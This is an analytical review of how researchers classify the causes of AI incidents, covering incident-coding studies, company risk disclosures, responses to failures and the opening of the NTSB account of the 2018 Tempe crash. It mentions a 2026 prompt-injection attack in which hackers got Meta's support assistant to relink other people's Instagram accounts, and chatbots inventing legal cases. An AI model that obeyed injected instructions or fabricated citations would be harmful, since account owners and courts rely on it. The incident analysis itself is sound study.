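In 2025, two research teams read and coded several hundred incidents by hand. They built their own lists of causes, with labels for users and companies as well as for software. One team associated most of its incidents with the way people used AI, while the other traced more than half to decisions by organisations. Both cite an earlier study of AI products that don't work, and one team based its codebook on that study.

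### AI products that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that policymakers and critics too readily assume that AI products work, and so overlook the harm done by products that don't. They went through more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository and kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was supposedly AI or data-driven and its failure had led to the reported harm. They tagged what had gone wrong in each case and merged the tags into four groups:

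- Impossible tasks, which no system could do. The idea may be unsound (inferring criminality from a face), or the necessary data may not exist (an accurate record of when and where crimes occur).
- Engineering failures, meaning bad design, bad implementation or missing safety features. Idaho, for example, set limits on disability assistance with a formula based on records so faulty that the state had to throw out two-thirds of them.
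- Failures after deployment, when a system can't cope with new conditions, an attack or an unplanned use. Police in Las Vegas ran almost half of one year's facial recognition searches on unsuitable photographs.
- Communication failures, when somebody overstates or misrepresents what a system can do. Amazon promoted its facial recognition to police with a confidence threshold of 80% or 85%, but told critics that police should use 95% or 99%.

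Raji and colleagues give no counts for these types, so readers can't tell which are common.

The researchers call a task conceptually impossible when an extensive literature has already debunked it. If that literature came first, selling face-analysis software to judge criminality was a process failure, even though an impossible task sounds like a capability gap because nobody can make the system work. A company that knew the literature could have sold the software for something else.

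"Missing safety features" comes closer to naming a process failure than any label in the GMF, CSET or MIT schemes. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could turn off by waving at it. The company had found in testing that other movements might turn it off by accident. As Raji and colleagues point out, no sensor can recognise a wave perfectly, but the product also lacked a failsafe against accidental shutdown. The sensor's error may have been a capability gap even if leaving out the failsafe was a process failure. To be sure that the omission was a process failure, one would need to know that a suitable failsafe was available when Nest designed the detector.

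Raji and colleagues deliberately concentrated on the AI product and set aside failures in the institutions around it, so they classify the English-test scandal in Britain as a design failure, while Hoffmann coded it as a failure of human oversight. They think the makers of ETS's voice recognition system tuned it to put catching cheats ahead of protecting innocent candidates, though they admit they can't be sure. Of about 12,500 people who appealed against the resulting immigration decisions, 3,600 won. Both labels are reasonable, and the choice depends on whether the coder looks at the software or at the people who relied on it.

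### 499 generative AI incidents

Megan Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University adapted this taxonomy to generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, they combined the AIID with the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 incidents they judged to be the fault of a generative system. They excluded the OECD's monitor because software compiles it.

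Li and colleagues made Raji and colleagues' failure types more specific. "Implementation failures", for example, became three labels, one of which is hallucination, when a system presents false claims as facts. They used the MIT causal taxonomy to think of further possibilities, and added labels for use because so many of the incidents involved what people did with the systems. The result is a list of 14 failure modes:

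| Stage (incidents) | Failure mode | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Use (301) | Malicious use | 198 |
| | Undisclosed or unwelcome use, where people expected human work | 80 |
| | Improper use: a professional task without proper review of the output | 23 |
| | Contested use, where it is unclear whether anyone used AI | 7 |
| Development and evaluation (118) | Hallucination | 56 |
| | Failure to comply with contextual norms, such as producing gibberish | 36 |
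| | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting | 19 |
| | Failure of safety guardrails | 13 |
| | Failure of commonsense reasoning | 2 |
| Design (112) | Problematic data collection and use | 86 |
| | Poor quality training data | 25 |
| | Resource demands | 3 |
| Release (9) | Unanticipated use | 6 |
| | Lack of transparency about capabilities or limitations | 3 |

Coders could give an incident as many failure modes as applied, but they seldom gave more than one. The 499 incidents got 557 labels in total, so if every incident got at least one, at most 58 got a second. The coding instructions may be part of the reason, because they define a failure mode as the technical or user issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm". Under that definition, a root cause further back, such as a manager's decision to cut testing, would be easy to leave out.

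Two of the researchers coded the incidents. They trained together on a random tenth, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. This is more careful than the MIT repository's procedure, in which one person coded each entry. But they published no kappa, so readers don't know which categories were hard to tell apart. Undisclosed and improper use look difficult to separate, for example, since a professional who secretly relies on a chatbot and doesn't check its output fits both.

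When a report didn't establish whether anyone had come to harm, the coders assumed the worst. In one incident, a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down. The coders assumed that this was the wrong decision and that the user suffered significant harm. That assumption is defensible in a study of how badly things could go, but it also affects how the cause is coded. If the dog was dying in pain, the advice may have been right, in which case the system didn't fail. A coder who wanted to know why the system failed would have to leave this incident undecided.

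### Invented citations in court

In some of the 499 incidents, somebody asked a chatbot for legal precedents, it made some up, and they ended up in a court filing. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former "fixer", admitted that fake cases from Google's Bard had got into a filing. The coders labelled such incidents as both hallucination and improper use, and Li and colleagues explain that the harm required both. If the chatbot had given real cases, or if somebody had looked up the fake ones, the court would not have received false citations.

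A cause is necessary in this sense if the harm would not have happened without it. When an incident has two necessary causes, it makes no sense to divide the blame into percentages and split the prevention budget to match. Suppose there were ten such filings. A chatbot that never invented cases would have prevented all ten, and so would a lawyer who always checked. Each remedy would prevent 100% of the harm, and the total is 200% because the same filings are counted twice. The choice between remedies should depend on how much each costs and how reliably it works, which a count of causes doesn't measure.

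The two failures can also be judged differently, and the lawyer's is easier to judge. Looking up a case before citing it was normal practice long before chatbots, and it would have exposed the invention at once, so skipping it was a process failure. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce claimed not to have realised that ChatGPT could hallucinate. This helps explain why the lawyer trusted the output, but the lawyer could still have looked up the cases.

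The hallucination is harder to judge. Developers in 2023 probably did not know how to stop a chatbot from ever inventing a case, but they may have been able to make it decline requests for citations or to check its citations against a database of real judgments. If either safeguard was workable at the time, the incident involved two process failures by different parties; if not, it combined a capability gap with a process failure. The labels would be "hallucination" and "improper use" in both cases.

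In another of these cases, a litigant without a lawyer had asked ChatGPT for help. The same two labels apply, but it is less clear that this person had a practical way to check the output. Someone without legal training may not know where to look up a judgment, or that they should.

Reports on these filings are unusual because they include both causes. The court identifies the fake cases and asks how they got there, so the missing check is reported too. Most incidents have no such inquiry, so a second necessary cause could easily go unnoticed. At least 441 of the 499 incidents apparently have only one failure mode, which is therefore weak evidence that they had only one cause.

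### What "malicious use" leaves out

Malicious use is by far the most common failure mode, with 198 incidents. It covers cases where someone uses generative AI to harm others, for example through fraud, disinformation or non-consensual sexual images. The label identifies the wrongdoer, and in most of these cases nobody would dispute that label. But the malicious user may be only one of several necessary causes.

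Suppose two companies sell voice-cloning software. One requires every customer to upload a recording in which the speaker agrees to the cloning, and a fraudster gets past this check with a doctored recording. The other knows about such checks but leaves them out so that customers can sign up faster, and a second fraudster uses its software to clone a voice. Both incidents are malicious use. A coder might reasonably add "failure of safety guardrails" to the first, because that label covers safety features that fail, but none of the 14 failure modes covers a safety feature that was never installed. The coding would then show a technical failure only at the more careful company.

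"Unanticipated use" doesn't fit the second company, because the label applies to developers who failed to foresee a plausible use, and this company foresaw the fraud. Raji and colleagues' label "missing safety features" would have fitted. The full codebook may contain a similar label, since the list of 14 omits any that the coders did not apply to at least one of the 499 incidents.

To code the incidents involving "nudify" apps, a coder might have to examine the precautions of at least three parties: the user, the app maker and the developer of the underlying model. Where the reports identified the tool, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. Li and colleagues cite research showing that many of these apps don't even mention whether the person in the picture has consented or is an adult. The app maker's omission is obvious, although a serious consent check would defeat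 the purpose of most such apps. Li and colleagues also mention precautions for model developers, including restricting access and tracking later uses, but the label doesn't show whether these were workable for a model that anyone could download.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found some malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in the AIID, or about 9%, compared with 40% in Li and colleagues' dataset. The comparison is rough because the older figure covers all kinds of AI. Still, a label that hides developers' omissions distorts a study's results much more when it applies to 40% of incidents than when it applies to 9%.

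The 2021 paper also describes an older classification with one field for preventability and another for agency, in which a failure could be accidental, negligent, innocuous or malicious. "Negligent" is the category missing here, but a coder who could choose only one kind of agency per incident would probably still record the fraudster's malice rather than the company's negligence. To capture both, the coder would need to record agency separately for each party.

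### From correlations to recommendations

Li and colleagues want policymakers, developers and users to prioritize non-technical measures, such as public disclosure, teaching people about AI, and careful regulation. They also state that they generally cannot infer from the incident reports that a failure caused a harm, and they call their analysis "strictly correlative". In their May 2025 preprint, they already acknowledged that they often could not infer causes, but their abstract described most incidents as "caused by" use-related issues. They changed this to "associated with" in the published abstract.

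Even the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same two people coded both the failure mode and the harm, usually from the same report, and the definitions overlap. The definition of malicious use includes fraud, defamation and sexual images made without consent, which are also in the list of harms. Malicious use would therefore correlate with these harms whatever had caused the incidents.

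Proof of causation would not be enough to support the recommendation either, because the cause of a failure does not always determine whether the remedy should be technical. Hallucination is a development failure, but a lawyer can catch an invented case by hand. A cloned voice in a scam is a use-related failure, but the best remedy may be a technical check in the cloning software. Li and colleagues argue that preventing one of several combined failures may prevent the harm, and they take this as a reason to teach the public about AI. The reasoning is sound, but it supports working on the model equally well.

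Education would also address only some of the use-related incidents. It might help potential victims recognise a deepfake, but it won't dissuade people who intend to commit fraud. It applies most directly to improper use, which accounts for 23 incidents, or less than 5% of the total.

Li and colleagues also recommend two technical measures, tracking where content came from and detecting synthetic content, which they argue can effectively reduce deepfake scams, fraud and extortion. The incidents can't support this, because the study does not compare cases with and without such measures. The paper fairly reports other researchers' objections that a fake sexual image still harms its victim when everyone knows it is fake, and that misinformation may depend more on how people distribute it than on how easily they can make it.

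Their case for outside oversight is stronger, because it depends mainly on who was harmed. Most of the incidents harmed people who had never interacted with the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. Developers have little commercial reason to protect people who aren't their customers, so someone else may have to make them. News reports usually identify the victim even when they don't explain the failure, so this finding is more reliable than the counts of failure modes. However, it doesn't show whether regulators should require technical or non-technical measures.

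Li and colleagues suggest using their correlations to decide where to investigate causes more rigorously, for example through failure mode and effects analysis. In this method, engineers list each function of a system, how it could go wrong, and the cause and effect of each failure. Engineers need access to the system's components to do this, which press reports don't provide.

### 202 privacy and ethics incidents

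In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) studied only privacy and ethical issues, but across all kinds of AI. From 622 AIAAIC reports dated 2023 and 2024, they selected the 210 that the repository had labelled as either type of issue. They removed duplicates, added new reports until November 2024, and excluded those without a verified harm, risk or public concern, which left 202 reports.

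The repository's labels missed many suitable cases. Hadan and colleagues read a random 20 of the unselected reports and found that 12 also met their definitions. The sample is small, but if the same proportion held for the other 412 reports, the study left out about 250 eligible incidents, more than it included. The researchers kept their selection because the extra cases showed similar patterns. This is a fair argument that the list of causes is nearly complete, but a much weaker one that the percentages would have stayed the same.

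Two researchers independently coded the same reports over about six weeks. They met after each round to resolve disagreements and revise the codes, then reviewed everything in a final session. They report no kappa or other measure of agreement. A figure from the early rounds would have meant little because the codes were still changing, but the researchers could have measured agreement by independently recoding a sample once the codebook was final.

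An incident could have several causes. These are the counts:

| Group (incidents) | Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational (117) | Lack of informed consent or transparency | 81 |
| | Legal non-compliance | 32 |
| | Poor business ethics | 22 |
| | Lack of AI policy on media platforms | 12 |
| | Lack of data protection | 6 |
| | Vague policy information | 6 |
| | Lack of fail-safe measures | 4 |
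| Human (69) | Abuse of AI tools | 54 |
| | Lack of trust in AI | 6 |
| | Over-trusting AI | 5 |
| | Employees' malicious actions | 4 |
| AI technical (25) | Misinterpretation, hallucination, malfunction or inefficiency | 21 |
| | Potential AI bias | 7 |
| AI developer (10) | Programming AI with problematic functions | 10 |
| Governmental (8) | Legal loophole | 5 |
| | Swaying public opinion | 3 |
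| No information (15) | | 15 |

Organisational causes contributed to 58% of the incidents, and technical ones to 12%. Hadan and colleagues conclude that poor organisational decisions and legal non-compliance do widespread harm. They add that regulation alone may not be enough, because companies and public bodies were breaking existing rules. They call for external enforcement and audits.

The selection of incidents accounts for part of this result. Many of these cases count as privacy incidents because someone used people's data without their consent, so "lack of informed consent" partly repeats the reason for including them. A study of robot accidents would find this cause far less often, regardless of how the manufacturers behaved.

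Only 90 of the 202 incidents involved concrete harm, and many of the others were controversies. In South Korea, more than 56,000 parents opposed a plan for AI-powered textbooks, and the government delayed it. Hadan and colleagues code the cause as a lack of trust in AI. That explains the opposition, but nothing had failed yet and no pupil had been harmed, so the incident can't be classified as a capability gap or a process failure.

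### The evidence behind an organisational label

Phrases like "legal non-compliance" and "poor business ethics" sound like findings of fault. Their reliability depends on who established the facts, which varies greatly between the examples Hadan and colleagues give.

Legal non-compliance has some of the best evidence, because an official body has sometimes examined the conduct and reached a decision. The Dutch regulator, for example, fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, for processing people's biometric data without a legal basis and for failing to answer their requests for access. But the label also covers companies that faced lawsuits, which are only allegations until a court rules. Legal action or penalties of any kind, including lawsuits and arrests, followed 42 of the 202 incidents, so most had no official finding to rely on.

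The example of poor business ethics is weaker. A whistleblower alleged that Tesla kept selling its self-driving technology despite knowing of safety risks. If so, the company may have skipped a workable precaution, such as limiting where drivers could use the system. But the label's definition requires "deliberate" deployment of something untested, unsafe or unethical, and the evidence for what Tesla knew is one insider's account.

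When coders attributed an incident to media platforms' lack of AI policy, they may have had to infer that cause from the outcome. For example, Hadan and colleagues treat the wide spread of a deepfake scam on TikTok as exposing the platform's failure to moderate. The definition refers to the absence of "effective" guidelines or monitoring, so it would cover both a platform with no rules and one that used the best available detectors but still missed some deepfakes. The first is probably a process failure, while the second could be a capability gap.

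Coders can assign some labels without inside information. Anyone could read Adobe's updated terms of service and see whether they were vague. Anyone could also see that a chatbot storing users' photos and conversations accepted weak passwords. Requiring stronger passwords is a long-established and simple precaution, so a breach caused by weak passwords would have been a clear process failure.

A supermarket case from New Zealand is nearly as clear, and like the court filings it had more than one cause. Facial recognition matched a Māori woman with a photograph of another woman whom the store had banned for shoplifting. The Māori woman showed staff three forms of photo identification, but they still accused her of theft and told her to leave. Hadan and colleagues use the incident to illustrate potential AI bias and over-trusting AI. It is uncertain whether anyone could have prevented the false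 match, but her identification gave staff a workable way to check it, and they ignored the result. The report includes this detail because the victim described it.

Legal non-compliance may be the safest label to treat as a process failure, since the law specifies what the company should have done, but there are exceptions because a law can require a result that nobody knows how to achieve. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. In five of the incidents, developers tried to delete false information or correct a system's behaviour, and the problem came back after a while. One of these systems was apparently a chatbot that had produced false claims that a German journalist had committed serious crimes, mixing up the journalist with defendants in court cases the journalist had covered. A developer in this position could be breaking the law because of a capability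 gap, though there may have been a cruder fix, such as blocking all answers about that person.

In four other incidents, developers refused to address false output and withheld details of their systems from government agencies. They may have had a fix and declined to use it, or had no fix and not wanted to admit it. These nine cases are more useful than any of the counts for telling a capability gap from a process failure, because they describe what developers did once they knew about the problem. A coder who looked only at the cause "misinterpretation, hallucination, malfunction or inefficiency" would miss this, because that cause can apply whether a developer tried to correct the output or refused.

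Hadan and colleagues acknowledge that they can identify when a developer or deployer was involved in an incident but cannot fully determine the internal decisions and management practices behind it. This is because most of the reports came from outside the organisations. Victims and the general public disclosed 76 of the incidents, the media 49 and legal authorities 46, while AI developers disclosed six, the organisations using the systems four, and whistleblowers three. The finding that 117 incidents had organisational causes is therefore based mostly on outsiders' accounts. Outsiders can often tell that a company did not ask for consent, but seldom whether anybody at the company proposed a safeguard and was overruled.

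### Why the two studies emphasise different causes

Li and colleagues associate 60% of their incidents with use, while Hadan and colleagues find organisational causes in 58% of theirs. Both could be right, because the studies cover different incidents. A dataset restricted to generative AI will include many incidents caused by fraudsters. Privacy cases include face recognition in shops and the monitoring of employees, where the organisation itself is usually using the system. Li and colleagues also drew on two databases instead of one, each with its own rules for admitting incidents.

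The codebooks would produce different results even from the same incidents. Both studies include a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly pushed down the US stock market in 2023. Li and colleagues use it as an example of malicious use, while Hadan and colleagues list it among the incidents caused by media platforms' lack of AI policy. The harm probably depended on both the person who made the picture and the platforms that let it spread, but Li and colleagues have no label for the platforms' part.

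The two studies can give similar conduct different labels and put it under different headings. When a developer collects people's data without their informed consent, Li and colleagues call this "problematic data collection and use" and file it under design. Hadan and colleagues call much the same conduct "lack of informed consent" and file it under organisational causes. A reader who compares only the headings would conclude that one study found a technical problem and the other a management problem.

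Hadan and colleagues also assigned more causes per incident, about 1.5 (excluding the 15 incidents with no information) compared with 1.1 failure modes in the other study. With seven organisational labels in the codebook, coders have more chances to add one to an incident that already has a malicious user or a faulty model as a cause. This raises the organisational share even if the incidents are the same.

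It is therefore better to compare individual labels than groups. Malicious use accounts for 40% of Li and colleagues' generative AI incidents, and abuse of AI tools for 27% of Hadan and colleagues' privacy and ethics incidents. Data collection problems appear in 17% of Li and colleagues' incidents, and a lack of consent or transparency in 40% of Hadan and colleagues'. Gaps of about this size are to be expected because the two teams chose different kinds of incidents, so they are little evidence that the teams disagree about why AI causes harm.

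## Evidence from earlier risk disclosures and later fixes

When press reports don't show whether a company could have prevented a failure, a coder can look for evidence from before and after the incident. The company may have already known how to prevent the problem if it had warned of it, and a fix may have been available all along if the company made it soon afterwards. Both inferences concern the second question in the opening section, whether anyone knew of a workable measure at the time. Researchers have collected a lot of data on warnings and responses, but mostly to study transparency and accountability.

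### Company filings before and after 1,901 incidents

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks to investors, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* compares these filings with incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor.

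To merge the databases, the researchers joined records that shared an AIID number or a news article. They then grouped similar records dated within 45 days of each other and used a language model to decide which described the same event. They also removed OECD items in which nobody was harmed or AI played no part. This left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, about two-thirds of them from the OECD's monitor alone. Only 2,230 involved a company that files with the SEC, and 1,901 of these had suitable filings from both before and after the incident. The comparison therefore leaves out OpenAI, although it was involved in more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

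Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 assigned each incident to one of the 24 MIT subdomains, which the study calls risk types, and labelled passages about AI in the filings the same way. It agreed closely with a human coder, with a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, recoded a tenth of the incidents. Across three runs, the kappa between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 for risk type but lower, at 0.66 to 0.84, for who had deployed the system.

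The researchers then checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's risk type before it happened, and whether it did so in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself:

| Outcome | Disclosed before? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

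Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false information, security flaws and unreliable performance. They did so for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The researchers argue that this is because companies disclose what might cost them money, and disinformation rarely gives any one person a claim against a company. This is plausible, but the study did not measure what the incidents cost.

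### Warnings without remedies

Even a very general warning could count as a match for an incident. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk that Bing Chat would make things up. Two language models checked 94 of the covered incidents, and each found that the company's warning described the right kind of harm in 89 of them. But by the main coder's count, 43 of those warnings were general sentences about the company's AI as a whole or about another system. Tesla's warnings were usually specific, because it had told investors about crashes involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Only 5 of Alphabet's 27 warnings were specific.

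The timing of the warnings also suggests that many had little to do with what a company knew about its own systems. Companies began disclosing a type of risk 972 times, and 94% of these disclosures came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% of the 972 came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but probably more because companies changed what they write about AI in general than because they learned more about particular faults.

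Even a relevant warning may not show whether a remedy existed. In August 2018, Microsoft told investors that datasets might "contain biased information". That November, a study reported that Microsoft's face-analysis software attributed more negative emotions to black basketball players than to white ones. The warning shows that Microsoft knew about biased data as a general problem, but not that anyone had tested this product for it or knew how to correct it. A company has good reason to warn investors about a problem it can't solve, so a warning is as compatible with a capability gap as with a process failure.

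The absence of a disclosure is equally hard to interpret. In December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no AI harms. But companies only have to disclose risks that matter to investors, and one warehouse accident may be too small to matter at a company of Amazon's size. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. The missing disclosure is therefore almost no evidence of what its warehouse engineers knew.

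Companies seldom mention a specific AI incident in the filings that follow it. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched a year of filings after each of 307 AIID incidents involving 21 US-listed companies. Only four incidents (1.3%) received a specific mention. For another 278, the filings contained only generic language about risk, which matched both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 cases. The incidents that were specifically mentioned mostly had large financial or legal consequences, such as the roughly $478 million that General Motors reported in connection with its robotaxi company, Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla emphasise that a missing disclosure does not imply that the company broke the law.

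### What would make a warning good evidence

One of the matched incidents shows why a coder would also need earlier risk disclosures. Starting in April 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses the hackers controlled. That January, Meta had warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Prompt injection means slipping a model instructions that make it misbehave, so Meta knew about this general kind of attack at least 11 weeks before the first known harm.

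In its January filing, Meta also wrote that its AI work might introduce vulnerabilities that were "not fully mitigated". This wording does not establish a capability gap, because a workable measure need not stop every prompt injection. Meta could perhaps have prevented the assistant from changing an email address until the owner had confirmed the change through the old one. To classify the incident as a process failure, a coder would want a document from before 17 April 2026, such as a security review, that described such a check and showed that Meta could have added it. The coder would also need evidence that Meta left the check out or implemented it badly. The January filing provides none of this. In its next filing, on 30 April, Meta changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" but did not mention the attack.

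Developers' own documents are sometimes more useful. Many developers publish a model card, a short description of a model's uses and limits, alongside the model. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with distinct text about risks.

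Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract and classify the risks, and it matched their manual classification for 84% of a sample of 50. They then compared the cards with the MIT repository and with 869 AIID incidents. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks developers mentioned but 27% of incidents. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks developers mentioned, 17% of the repository's entries and 22% of incidents. They conclude that both developers and researchers have blind spots about misuse and misinformation.

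"Blind spot" is too strong if it means that developers were unaware of these risks. Shares add up to 100%, so writing more about bias lowers the share for everything else. The comparison used all 37,401 mentions of risks, and the 4% about malicious use still amounts to about 1,500 mentions, though many were probably copies, since 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. More importantly, Rao and colleagues compared totals and did not match each incident with the card for the model involved, so their figures can't show whether the developer of a particular system had foreseen a particular failure.

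Still, some cards include warnings specific enough for a coder to use. "Makes mistakes" is too vague to help, but other cards state that a model "should not be used as a substitute for professional legal advice". This identifies both a risk and a precaution, because a user can avoid using the model for that task or have a lawyer check its output. Suppose a firm read such a card but sold the model's unchecked answers as legal advice, and a client lost a case as a result. The dated card would be strong evidence of a process failure by the firm, even if nobody knew how to make the model reliable.

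### How people respond to incidents

For evidence from after an incident, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 news articles from the same three databases. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini found at least one response to an incident in about 6,900 of them. The researchers started with 23 labels from MIT's taxonomy of mitigations, which its creators had compiled from published frameworks, and added nine for responses that didn't fit:

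- restricting or removing a feature
- limiting where or how people can use a system
- action by courts or the police
- regulation and other government measures
- compensation and financial penalties
- restrictions on selling or buying the system
- denial of responsibility
- investigation of the incident
- training and support for workers, users or victims

GPT-5-mini could give each text up to five of the 32 labels, and it made 23,994 assignments in all. The nine new labels account for 9,629 of these, or 40%. On average, the model used each new label about 1,070 times and each old one about 625 times. Responses such as withdrawing a feature, suing or denying responsibility are therefore common, although the frameworks behind MIT's taxonomy had no separate labels for them.

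Popchanovska and colleagues reviewed 300 randomly chosen texts by hand, and examined a 5% sample each time they revised the instructions. The share of labels in each category changed by 1–3% between versions. The results were stable, but a model can repeat the same mistake, and the researchers published neither a kappa nor an error rate. They also counted labels per article, not per incident, so a widely reported event may contribute the same response many times.

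The bigger problem for judging whether a failure was preventable is that many of these responses are not fixes. Suing a company, compensating a victim or denying responsibility leaves the system unchanged. Other responses may be real fixes but inadequate. One article in the dataset reports that YouTube had removed more than 50 channels, restricted some videos by age and begun using machine learning to find harmful content, but according to the headline, its app for children was still showing disturbing videos.

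Withdrawing a system is not good evidence either, because giving it up altogether doesn't count as a workable measure under the definition in the opening section. Air Canada suspended its customer-service chatbot after having to honour a refund policy the chatbot had invented, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. Keeping the chatbot and making it quote the official policy would have been more informative, since that would at least have shown what was possible by then.

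### Who responds, and why

The AIID began tagging official responses in 2023, hoping that developers and deployers would explain what had gone wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* found that 48 of 962 incidents had at least one tagged response, with 163 tagged reports in total. Only five of these were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest included comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from companies, and many reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

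Incidents in which nobody had identified the developer or the deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes, and people often campaigned for new laws because they had no company to hold responsible. For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, the AIID tagged 21 responses, covering the school, the police, victims and legislators. By contrast, incidents in which one organisation both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses.

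The researchers think companies' responses depended partly on who was harmed and who could apply pressure. Regulators and courts could force a company to engage. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, but when a later incident harmed an organisation, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and with so few cases the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a missing response as a sign that no remedy existed, since the company may have had one and felt no pressure to use it or talk about it.

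Official statements contain little about causes. Microsoft and Google promised to improve after the failures of Tay and the Gemini image generator, as did the operator of a security robot that hit a toddler, but none of them explained what they had learned or would do differently. Attempts to shift the blame can be more informative. After a tool for predicting sepsis performed worse in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model. Tailoring was a workable measure if the hospital had that option and using it would have prevented the errors. The developer had an obvious motive to point to customers, so a coder would want to see the instructions the hospital received.

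### When a fix shows that a failure was preventable

A real fix might still have been invented after the incident, and how quickly it appeared is a clue to whether it was. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles within about a month of an accident in October 2023, which suggests that the change needed no major new research. But its engineers may not have known before the accident that the software needed changing. A slow response is also ambiguous, since the company may have been working on a hard problem or avoiding an expensive one.

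Publicity and legal pressure also make later fixes harder to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that the Cruise recall, Meta's closure of Facebook's face recognition system and new safeguards for Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, all followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Pressure can make a company willing to use a remedy it already had, in which case the earlier delay looks like a process failure. It can also make a company give up a useful feature because the publicity has become too damaging. Meta closed its system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, but the closure doesn't show that Meta had known how to run face recognition without violating people's privacy.

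Coders can more easily judge whether a fix was possible earlier when it changes human procedures than when it changes software. Detroit's police announced new safeguards for facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Rules for officers rarely depend on new technology, so the police could probably have adopted these earlier. The coder would still have to check that the new rules would have prevented those arrests and that someone had known they were needed.

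The coder needs a more detailed history for a software fix. On 15 August 2023, My AI posted an unintelligible image to Snapchat's Stories feature, which alarmed some users. Snap blamed a glitch, which it said it had fixed. Snap had named no AI harm in its annual report that February, and in October it published a new passage warning that its AI products might "fail to perform as intended". These facts don't establish that Snap had failed to foresee the problem or that it found the problem easy to solve, though they might suggest both.

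A dated record of the software change would show what Snap did, and later tests could confirm that it worked. The coder would then need evidence from before 15 August that the same remedy was available and that someone knew why it was needed. If engineers had reported the fault in July and postponed a patch they had already written, this would be a process failure. If the fault first appeared on 15 August, the coder would have to ask whether an ordinary test would have found it earlier.

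## Two investigated incidents: the 2018 Tempe crash and the 2026 UK security test

Coders rarely have the kind of detailed history, with dates, that they needed for the Snapchat case. Investigators have published something close to this for two incidents, a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 and a security test in the United Kingdom in 2026. In both cases, coders can check the usual labels against evidence that reporters did not have.

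### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the car from a Volvo SUV. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign blame, examined the car's sensor data, video of the operator and phone records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, slightly simplified here:

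| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
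| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency but holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating a person walking across the road as an object that had just appeared. The NTSB adds that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

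The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so in an emergency the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the maximum braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

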